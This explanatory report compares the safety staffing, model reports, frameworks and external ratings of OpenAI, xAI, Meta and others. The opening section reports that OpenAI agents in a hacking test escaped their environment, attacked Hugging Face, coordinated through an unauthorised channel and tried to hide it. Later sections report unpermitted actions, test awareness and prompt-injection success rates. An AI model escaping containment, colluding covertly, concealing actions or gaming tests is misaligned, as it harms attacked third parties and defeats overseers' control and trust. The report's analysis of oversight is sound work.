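In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' skill at cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked other companies that summer, communicated with each other without permission and tried to hide what they had done.

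OpenAI later let two outside organisations examine its internal records: METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which also works on AI safety. They reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

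The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI, with about 200 safety staff, failed to contain its agents and then took a week to notice. Either the automatic monitoring it had described to FLI didn't cover this test, or the alerts didn't reach anyone who would act on them in time.

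Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported Heidecke's departure on 11 July, the day the attack began, so his exit can't have been a response to it. The upheaval among OpenAI's safety leaders might have distracted the staff, but nobody has shown that it did, and OpenAI had presumably set up the test some time before.

The incident shows that a large safety staff is not enough to keep agents contained. Most of the 200 did other work, such as writing rules for a chatbot or training it to refuse harmful requests, which does nothing to seal a test environment. For containment, a few engineers who build and check such environments may matter more than everyone else on the list.

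A large safety staff still makes a difference, though, and the lack of a reported attack by Grok similar to this one doesn't show that xAI is safer. A developer with hundreds of safety staff can run more ambitious tests on more capable agents, and each test is another chance for something to go wrong. A developer that doesn't test its agents' hacking skills avoids the risk of losing control of them during a test, but it will learn what they can do only from how customers use them. OpenAI's staff also helped with the outside inquiry once the attack was known, which would have been hard for a team of two or three.

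Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood worked on the inquiry at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Ynet's *אחרי פרשות סוכני ה-AI*. They had 18 person-days to reconstruct the behaviour of more than a thousand agents, and METR and Redwood called the investigation brief.

### Dismissals and outside assessors

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety and alignment: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said that all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their dealings with an outside group.

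They dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his theory that the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said that OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email, which she had once needed for her work and had tried and failed to get the IT department to remove.

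Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI hasn't said what information it means. A company can have good reason to punish employees who pass on secrets, even about safety. But if talking to METR was Korbak's job, as he says, it must have been hard to see the line between doing it well and breaking the rules. The case resembles Devin Kim's at xAI, though OpenAI has offered more of an explanation than xAI had when Kim sued. OpenAI gave its reasons within days and told staff in a memo that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. This doesn't prove that those were the real reasons.

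The three dismissals reduced OpenAI's safety headcount of 200 by only 1.5%, but they could have a much larger effect on the staff who remain. The three people dismissed wrote to OpenAI's leaders that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and urged the company to keep working with outside researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. If the remaining safety staff still become more cautious about reporting problems, the company will learn less from them.

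Other evidence from those weeks counts in OpenAI's favour. Shortly before the dismissals, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had shown that the model didn't meet the company's safety requirements. Among other faults, the model took actions it didn't have permission to take. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, so the cancellation delayed the product line rather than ending it. Even so, it is a better-documented case of safety tests stopping a launch than Meta's delay of Muse, because OpenAI named both the model and the fault.

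Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who once led OpenAI's alignment work, has also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which expects him to help its Safety and Security Committee. He doesn't add to the safety staff, but as a director he can ask why managers ignored a warning. The Superalignment team had no one who could do that after it lost Sutskever.

In November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". Altman had promised such people the same access as employees. Some safety researchers were disappointed, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, HeadTopics' copy of an NPR report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal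 messages. OpenAI responded that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.

The assessors are not OpenAI's employees, so counting them as safety staff would repeat Glass.ai's mistake with bug hunters. They may still be more valuable than one would expect from their number, because OpenAI can't promote or dismiss them. A rule for assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, weakens that advantage. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Employees who remember what happened to Korbak would probably hesitate to approach an assessor.

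## What the safety teams publish: research, model reports and frameworks

Published work is indirect evidence of staffing. Somebody has to write the test questions, run the model on them, check the answers and write up the results, so a company that publishes almost nothing about safety probably has few people working on it.

If fourteen people sign a safety report, at least fourteen people worked on it, although safety may not be the main job of all of them. A missing report doesn't show that a company has few safety staff, because the company can test a model without publishing the results. It can also pay contractors, as Meta paid Irregular for hacking tests. The number of tests is a poor guide to staffing too, because one engineer can run a public multiple-choice benchmark in a few days, whereas a human uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's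 help, can occupy a team for months.

### Safety research

The Future of Life Institute tracks whether companies publish research relevant to extreme risks. It starts from a list that the watchdog AI Lab Watch last updated in September 2025, then adds newer papers and papers from companies not on the list. The institute ranked Anthropic first overall, partly because of its technical research. In summarizing Meta's progress, the institute mentioned a more detailed safety framework and rewards for reporting flaws, but no research. It found no sign that xAI was engaging with the risk of human extinction.

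xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has sixteen references. Three are by OpenAI, two are by Anthropic, and most of the others are papers from universities and nonprofits. The only xAI document among them is the company's safety framework.

xAI used much of this work directly. It trained Grok to reason about its refusal policy, a method similar to one that OpenAI had published. It checked for flattery with a test from Anthropic and for manipulation with a word game from OpenAI. It also built its tool for auditing Grok's behaviour on top of Petri 2.0, which Anthropic had released. There is nothing wrong with any of this, since researchers publish such tools so that others will use them. But it means that two or three people can produce a respectable range of test results if their rivals have done the research, so the range of tests in a model report is a poor guide to the size of the team.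 Nor do the references rank the rivals. Google DeepMind doesn't appear among them, and it has a large AGI safety group.

Meta has hired researchers who helped create two benchmarks that xAI uses: WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for weapons, and MASK, which measures honesty. Nathaniel Li and Summer Yue co-wrote the WMDP paper, and Cristina Menghini co-wrote the MASK paper. Yue was Meta's director of alignment in early 2026, and Li and Menghini are named on Meta's safety reports. Both papers are older than Meta Superintelligence Labs, so they are evidence of whom Meta hired rather than of what it has published. Still, a company that employs people who invented such tests can design new ones as well as run existing ones.

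### Grok 4 and the broken policy

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page for customers of its cloud service, and published no model report with it. Fortune (2025) asked a week later whether one existed and got no answer. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's outside adviser, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had run dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. If he was right, xAI had enough people to test the model, and what it lacked was the time or the will to publish.

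Microsoft's own staff tested Grok 4 and found it less aligned than the other models they had evaluated for the same service, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety tests.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, six weeks after the release. The final Risk Management Framework has the same date. In February xAI (2025) had published a draft of this framework that applied only to models not yet in development, and promised an update within three months. The update took six. Norman Mu credited his small team with both documents, and a team of two or three people could easily fall that far behind. Managers who gave the work a low priority would have caused the same delay.

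The framework's only release condition for misalignment was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark used to compare a model's answers to the same question in a setting that rewards lying and in a neutral one. Grok 4 passed with a rate of 43%. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. xAI said it planned to add other thresholds, and a first version can reasonably be incomplete. But the threshold was lenient even as a test of ordinary honesty, since a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would have passed.

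xAI broke the policy almost at once. The Information reported that the company's coding model Grok Code Fast 1 violated its terms, and that AI Lab Watch had spotted this. The evidence came from company documents, so somebody at xAI had recorded what an outsider needed to find the breach. Either nobody there compared the model with the policy, or somebody did and the release went ahead anyway. Stein-Perlman suspected the second, since he accused xAI of "trying to do so quietly". Devin Kim's allegation that Jimmy Ba misrepresented data about a model called Grok Code 1 would support him if a court upheld it. In that case extra evaluators would have made no difference.

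### xAI's later model cards

The card for Grok 4.20, which is eight pages long including references, appeared on 7 April 2026. AI CERTs' *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push* gives a date four weeks earlier for the model's release to developers.

xAI deserves credit for publishing some unflattering results. In chat, Grok refused nearly all of several thousand harmful requests in six languages. As an agent, it complied with 30% of malicious tasks, and attackers who hid instructions in the material it was working with succeeded 33% of the time. xAI also ran an alignment audit, using an automated tool to create situations that could lead the model to misbehave. When instructions from the business deploying the model encouraged misuse, Grok cooperated in 32% of cases, twice the rate of Grok 4.

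Petri 2.0 came out in 2026, after Mu, Vincent Stark and Alex Chen had announced their departures. Whoever adapted it for xAI, possibly only one or a few people, was therefore doing a kind of technical safety research in the same few months that a former employee called safety there "a dead org".

The card also has mistakes that a second reader should have caught. xAI wrote that Grok does worse than people on a set of questions about cloning genes, but its own results give Grok 67% and people 60%. The error matters because xAI included the questions to judge whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies with far more staff make mistakes too. Anthropic has had to correct figure captions in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, but xAI's mistake reversed the result of a test.

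xAI's argument about hacking was also weak. It concluded that Grok 4.20 didn't substantially increase the risk of cyberattacks because it was no better at hacking than the best existing models, but those models may be dangerous themselves.

xAI launched Grok 4.5 on 9 July 2026, again without a card, as Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, noted. The card followed five days later, and in xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) the company gave its main purpose as describing what the model can do. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated 12 August, has the same purpose. Tests of coding, office work, engineering and search fill 21 of its pages, and tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards fill 11.

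Those 11 pages contain more on product safety than the whole April card. xAI tested how the model responded to people in crisis, requests for child abuse material, and long conversations designed to wear down its refusals. It also gave a version without safeguards to outside evaluators, whom it didn't name, and they confirmed its findings on hacking. xAI reported that Grok 4.6 scored below its framework's safety thresholds for biology and chemistry, but the framework in force that summer has no numerical thresholds, so nobody outside the company can check this.

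The August card no longer includes the alignment audit. Two tests of the model's behaviour remain, one for honesty and one for flattery. The dishonesty rate was 1.9%, against 27% for Grok 4.20, but the two figures can't be compared because xAI had changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. xAI may have run an audit and left it out, or it may have moved the people who built the audit to other work. The published evidence suggests that its safety work shifted over the summer from research on control towards refusals and filters, which fits the jobs it was advertising.

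METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks and lists automated AI research among the three dangers they cover most often, because a model that speeds up AI development could make every other risk arrive sooner. FLI had criticised xAI for publishing no data on it. xAI has since published plenty, but as a selling point. It described how an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to make its own chat service faster and worked through 297 possible changes, three of which now run in the live product. So xAI has engineers who can measure this ability well, but it did not say what level of the ability would be too high.

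### The Muse Spark reports

Meta announced a safety report for Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, the day it launched the model. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* first covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with the evidence behind Meta's decision to launch, and then ordinary content safety and the model's general behaviour. Meta judged the remaining catastrophic risk acceptable for Muse Spark's use inside its own assistant, Meta AI. This is narrower than finding the model safe in general, and it wouldn't cover a release of the model's weights.

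At least one test came from outside Meta. University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* reports that Meta's scientists used PropensityBench, a set of high-stakes scenarios that researchers at the university and Scale AI had developed. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, also tested Muse Spark. According to *Meta Launches Muse Spark*, by the marketing company Social9, Apollo found that the model often recognised a scenario as a trap. That weakens any good result on loss of control, because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. xAI has the same problem. In its own audit, Grok 4.20 mentioned 9% of the time that it might be in a test, and xAI acknowledged that it couldn't rule out cases in which the model recognised a test without mentioning it.

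The report's author list is the closest thing to a safety staffing figure for Meta, which gave FLI none. PulseAugur, an automated news listing, shows fourteen names from the preprint version that Meta posted in June and then cuts off, so at least fourteen people contributed. This isn't a count of safety staff, because an author may have spent two weeks on the report and the rest of the year on something else. But it is several times the size of xAI's AI safety team in 2025.

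Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* assessed a version of the model that runs several agents at once, and concluded that it stayed at the same risk levels. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) followed on 9 July. Before safeguards, this model reached the threshold for high risk, though not for loss of control. Meta released it after judging that its protections reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower. The report names as its authors the two teams that Meta had listed for FLI, so the AI Security team works on evaluations as well as protecting Meta's own systems.

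Meta published three reports on one family of models within about three months, which suggests that it has a standing safety team rather than one assembled for a launch. The reports' conclusions are not fully independent, because Meta wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided what risk was acceptable. The same is true of every other developer in this comparison.

### Late reports at the established developers

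xAI is not the only company to have released a model first and explained its safety later. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks afterwards, with little detail on dangerous capabilities. Google regarded the March version as experimental, but members of the public were already using it. Fortune noted that OpenAI too had released models before their system cards, and that most leading developers had nevertheless published some safety information on their most powerful models, which xAI at that point had not.

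| Model | Release | Model report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Grok 4.20 | 10 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 4 weeks |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Announced the same day | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 16 April 2026 | None |
| Grok 4.5 | 9 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 5 days |

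Google DeepMind had dozens of safety researchers when it published its report late, so a late report is weak evidence of a small safety team. It is better evidence about whether a company is willing to hold a launch until the report is ready.

The companies differ more clearly in what their reports contain. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 runs to 232 pages, according to All Things How, a technology site, compared with eight for Grok 4.20. It covers alignment, safeguards, the thresholds in the company's framework and the model's welfare. Length is a crude measure, since a report can be padded, but many of those pages describe experiments, and a team of three could not have run them all in the few months between models.

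OpenAI's reports also connect a test result to a consequence. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with the protections the company's framework requires for "High" ability in cybersecurity. A reader can look up the threshold in the framework and then find in the card what OpenAI did about it, but can't find such a threshold for xAI's Grok 4.6.

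### The frameworks of xAI and Meta

METR's December 2025 comparison looked for nine common elements in each company's framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all nine. xAI had six, lacking conditions for halting a model's development, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, and a timetable for testing.

The version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework that METR read committed Meta to stopping development if a model reached the critical threshold and no safeguard could reduce the risk. FLI has since listed Meta among four companies that weakened or dropped such promises. The framework defined its thresholds by what a model would let people do, such as enabling a small group with low or moderate skills to carry out complex laboratory work on a biological weapon. No benchmark can settle whether a model would do that, so Meta needs biologists to say which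 steps are hard, people to test whether the model helps with them, and someone to weigh the results.

xAI's framework of August 2025 relied on benchmark scores, which need far fewer staff. Even so, xAI (2025) committed itself only to thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Scores do have one advantage over Meta's approach, which is that an outsider can check a number. AI Lab Watch could hardly have caught a breach of Meta's thresholds in the same way, because Meta's own experts decide whether a model has reached them.

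Both companies have since rewritten their policies. In April 2026 Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it called more rigorous. The new framework added loss of control to the original two dangers, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. By October Meta was calling its policy the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

The current framework from xAI (2026) took effect on 30 June. On paper, it fills two of the gaps METR found. xAI now promises to continue developing a model only if the risks are acceptable, and to carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year. But the framework sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so the one kind of breach that outsiders had caught would now be much harder to prove. A yearly assessment is also infrequent for a company that released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 in the three months after the framework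 took effect. xAI says it also evaluates each model before public release and *may* run smaller tests when it updates one.

xAI refers to "risk owners" but does not name them, give their posts or say what power they have to stop a release. Meta names its teams in its reports, and the Muse Spark 1.1 report gives an email address for Li. The reports show who did the tests, but not who could have refused the launch. The established developers are hardly better on this point. FLI could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement, and it urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group.

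Meta appears to have the staff to carry out most of its framework. Its reports cover all three dangers, two named teams wrote the latest report, and Meta continued its tests from one model to the next. But it is unclear how long Meta will keep these people, since the Virtue AI founders left quickly.

xAI's framework describes more work than the company has shown that it can do. Among its possible methods are expert panels, human uplift studies, simulations, and monitoring of public forums and software sites for signs of misuse. A company that did all of this for four kinds of risk would need dozens of people. The cards for Grok 4.20 and 4.6 contain benchmarks, refusal tests and some outside testing, but no human uplift study. A much smaller group could have produced them, particularly with tests that other companies had already written.

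## External ratings: the FLI AI Safety Index and SaferAI

Two nonprofits score the companies on their frameworks, model reports and other disclosures. FLI publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades each company's overall handling of safety. SaferAI, a French organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk, scores their written policies in much finer detail. Neither counts safety staff, but each applies the same criteria to every company, which nobody has yet managed to do with headcounts.

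### How FLI grades a company

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth and latest edition of the index in July 2026. It chose 37 indicators, each a collection of facts about one aspect of a company's conduct, and sorted them into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
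| Safety frameworks | 4 | Written policy on severe risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy and research for controlling very capable AI |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, stance on regulation |

FLI collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents and news reports. In April it also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters companies seldom disclose, and five replied. It then gave the evidence to seven outside reviewers from universities and nonprofits. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who directs a research centre on AI governance at Oxford.

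The reviewers gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. FLI told them what standard each letter stood for, but not how much weight to give each indicator. One reviewer could base most of a risk assessment grade on tests for biological weapons, while another could care more about whether outsiders had checked the results. FLI converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

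Because the six domains count equally, an indicator matters more in a domain with fewer indicators. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four in existential safety would determine about 4% of a company's overall score, and each of the ten in information sharing would determine less than 2%.

No indicator measures how many people work on safety. The closest is "Technical AI Safety Research", which tracks what a company publishes. The indicators for dangerous-capability evaluations, human uplift trials and monitoring of models used inside the company also cover work that requires specialists. All of these measure output, so a company with fifty researchers who publish nothing could score the same as one with no researchers.

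The reviewers can still take staff into account if they know about them. Some slightly raised the framework grades of two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, because they have dedicated safety teams, although neither has published a framework. The survey includes questions about such teams, and the answers were part of the evidence.

Two criteria in FLI's evidence from a year earlier come closer still to measuring safety staffing. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) scores companies on whether they have an executive risk officer "with sufficient resources" and whether they have a central risk function. Anthropic scored 75% on the first, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored zero, and all five scored zero on the second. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did have safety staff at the time, so even these criteria measure formal posts more than the number of people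 doing safety work.

### Four sets of grades

The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), came out that December and covered six companies. Three more followed in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026.

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
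| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C in 2026 because its score fell by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 boundary. FLI calls the new score a C+ in one part of its text and a C in another. xAI's score of 0.65 is an F, but 0.70 would have been a D-.

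Small changes in the overall score mean little with so few reviewers. If all seven had graded every domain, the score would be an average of 42 grades, and changing one grade by a full letter would move the score by about 0.02. Some reviewers skipped some domains, so each grade counted for more. Anthropic's last three scores are therefore effectively the same.

xAI's fall of 0.52 between the last two editions is too large to blame on one severe reviewer. Meta's rise of 0.22 is less secure. A single reviewer who graded Meta about a letter and a half higher in every domain could have produced it, and the panel had a new member in 2026, Trager. FLI also gave specific reasons for the improvement, though, and Meta's score has now gone up in three editions running.

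Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the ranking, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta would have placed fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai had both dropped below that score. Meta's score is still much closer to those of the companies below it than to Google DeepMind's.

For most of 2025, when xAI's AI safety team reportedly had two or three people, FLI's panels graded xAI slightly above Meta. Anyone who used the index to compare their safety staffing that year would have concluded that xAI had the larger safety effort.

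### Why xAI fell and Meta rose

The Future of Life Institute gave xAI and Meta nearly the same grades in three of the six domains in summer 2025. A year later, Meta's grades were higher than xAI's in five domains and the same in the sixth.

| Domain | xAI, 2025 | xAI, 2026 | Meta, 2025 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | D- | D | D+ |
| Current harms | D+ | F | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D | D+ | C- |
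| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | C- | F | D- | D+ |
| Information sharing | C+ | D | D | D+ |

Most of xAI's fall came from governance, information sharing and current harms. Its grade rose for risk assessment, the domain that depends most directly on having people to run tests, so the index is poor evidence that xAI tested its models less in 2026 than in 2025. The reviewers still criticised xAI for making too little effort to draw out what its models can do, and one found "gaping holes" in its testing.

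xAI's grade for current harms reflects Grok's sexual images of children and its use to undress people in photographs, both of which reviewers cited. FLI had also just added an indicator for serious incidents and the company's response to them, so the image scandal would have lowered xAI's grade less under the old indicators. Meta lost marks in the same domain, where one reviewer called it "notorious for kids' safety issues" and mentioned a $375 million jury finding.

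The governance grades are harder to interpret. Three of the four governance indicators and 16 of the 35 survey questions concern whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Meta and Google DeepMind got credit for details they gave in the survey or for related arrangements, such as an anonymous hotline. xAI answered the two previous surveys but not this one, and its grade fell from C- to F. Meta skipped the December 2025 survey but answered the next one, and its grade rose.

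This pattern suggests that part of the change reflects willingness to fill in a form. Filling it in is also one of the ten information-sharing indicators, but this has little direct effect on the overall score. If all ten counted equally, going from an A to an F on that indicator would lower a company's overall score by about 0.07 points. The loss of evidence for the other indicators probably lowered xAI's score much more.

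When the Future of Life Institute (2025) announced the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, it attributed the gap between the leading companies and the rest partly to limited disclosure and weak evidence of systematic safety processes. In 2026 it acknowledged that poor transparency is difficult to tell apart from poor safety work.

xAI's silence is some evidence that it lacked a good safety team, since describing one would have taken little effort and helped its grade. But xAI had also stopped answering most questions from the press, so it may not care what outsiders think.

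The Future of Life Institute (FLI) found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. That was a little too harsh even judging by public material alone, because xAI had published an alignment audit of Grok 4.20 in April. The reviewers could reasonably reply that one audit isn't enough to show a meaningful team, particularly when the company names no one in charge. FLI's website listed no progress at all for xAI.

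The cut-off date came before xAI's current framework and its longer model reports for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, but also before Devin Kim's lawsuit, which would have counted against the company on whistleblowing.

FLI attributed Meta's improvement mostly to substantive changes. Meta had published a framework with more detail on how it identifies risks and anticipates attacks, and it paid outsiders to report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. It had also run more tests and allowed more outside testing. Reviewers noted that Meta had begun to engage with the risks of advanced AI after its change of leadership. They still found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate and complained that the board had no power over releases.

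Meta's improvement did not extend to existential safety, where both it and xAI got an F. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher only because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers. Research staff should therefore make the most difference in this domain, but the scoring scale barely reflects it. Anthropic and OpenAI got only a D+, worth 1.3 points, so a large body of published research raised their overall scores by only about 0.2 points compared with a company that had none.

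### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, scored six companies from 0 to 5. SaferAI assessed how each company attacked its own models to find flaws, anticipated possible threats and planned to reduce them. Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that xAI got 0 because it had published almost nothing about these practices. Anthropic scored highest with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta "very weak".

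Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, hoped xAI would publish something within six months so he could raise its grade. xAI published its draft framework four months later. In SaferAI's second ratings, in July 2025, xAI rose from 0% to 18% and Meta from 14% to 22%, according to TIME. Anthropic's score fell, partly because it had dropped commitments on insider threats shortly before releasing Claude 4. SaferAI had also made its method more detailed, so the two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable.

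SaferAI's fullest account of the method is Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which rates twelve companies. It uses 65 criteria in four dimensions that count equally:

- risk identification, or how a company finds out what could go wrong;
- risk analysis and evaluation, or how much risk it will accept and what measurements would trigger action;
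- risk treatment, or what it will do to reduce the danger;
- risk governance, or who decides and who checks the decision.

SaferAI took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores a company on each criterion from 0%, if the company's framework doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, if the framework's treatment of it is exemplary. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency. Unlike FLI, SaferAI publishes the reasons for every score, with quotations.

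| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5 | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | Weak | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | Very weak | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Weak | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0 out of 5 | 18% | 16% |

These are low marks, but no company does well by this standard. The median of the twelve companies in the December paper is 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a young industry against others with decades of practice. They also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion.

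That figure implies that a few capable policy writers could, in principle, almost triple a typical company's score by adopting commitments from the other companies' frameworks, even if the company hired no evaluators. Keeping those commitments would take far more people, but the score doesn't depend on whether the company keeps them.

Meta, xAI and Anthropic have all replaced the documents behind these scores. FLI dates SaferAI's latest update of its ranking to July 2026.

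### Why Meta came out above Google DeepMind

SaferAI put Meta two points above Google DeepMind in July 2025 and one point above it in December. This is surprising at first sight, because Google DeepMind had an established and fast-growing AGI safety group and Meta was about to reorganise its AI work again.

Campos told TIME that Google scored low, despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contained few solid commitments. In the December paper, Stelling and colleagues explain the ranking similarly. Meta described specific catastrophes and how they might happen, and made more detailed promises about monitoring its models after release. Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

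| Dimension | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 22% | 23% | 22% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 27% | 21% |
| Risk treatment | 27% | 20% | 5% |
| Risk governance | 11% | 15% | 16% |
| Overall | 20% | 21% | 16% |

Google DeepMind scored higher on risk treatment, which covers actual safeguards, but Meta made up for this by stating more clearly which outcomes it wanted to prevent and who would make decisions. Meta's one-point overall lead is too small to mean much. The paper gives Meta's risk analysis score as 27% in its tables and 30% in its text, and that difference alone changes the overall score by almost a point.

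xAI shows even better how a written statement can lift a score. FLI's evidence for summer 2025 includes SaferAI's analysis, and on "Setting a Risk Tolerance", the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gives xAI 57%, Meta 24%, OpenAI 16%, Anthropic 7% and Google DeepMind 3%. A risk tolerance is the maximum harm a company is willing to risk, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity.

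Three criteria measure whether the company defines its risk tolerance in words, partly in numbers, and fully in numbers. xAI got 90%, 75% and 50%, an average of about 72%. These criteria make up 80% of the item. All five companies got zero for the remaining 20%, which concerns how they arrived at the tolerance, so xAI scored 57% on the item. The item accounts for almost 9% of a company's total score, so it added five percentage points to xAI's total and about a quarter of a point to Google DeepMind's. xAI therefore got more than a quarter of its 18% total for stating how much harm it would accept.

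xAI's draft framework didn't cover its existing models, so the company could state a strict tolerance without having to meet it for Grok. After the final version appeared in August, xAI's score on the item dropped to 13%. Meta's and OpenAI's scores hardly changed, so the new text is the likeliest explanation. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had removed specific capability thresholds that were in the draft.

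The governance scores from the same period are even stranger. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI 75% for a "strong speak-up culture" and Meta 0%. If Devin Kim's lawsuit is accurate, xAI fired him about two months later for speaking up about safety. xAI also scored 75% for having a clearly defined owner for each risk, while Google DeepMind scored 0%, although xAI's later framework doesn't name these owners. Overall, xAI scored 23% for governance and Google DeepMind 16%.

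In July 2025 SaferAI rated a company with two or three people on its AI safety team only two points below one with at least 30 full-time equivalents in technical safety research. The ratings may be a fair measure of policy documents, but they are close to useless as a guide to safety staffing.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than its framework promises, and cite xAI's late model report for Grok 4 as an example of doing less. They also note that their criteria test whether a process exists, not how good it is, so a company could earn marks for thresholds that are too high to catch anything.

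Scoring documents is still defensible, because outsiders can only hold a company to promises it has written down. California law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A company with good habits and vague rules could also abandon those habits without breaking any rule. Google DeepMind's low score is a fair warning of that risk, even if its staff were doing more than Meta's.

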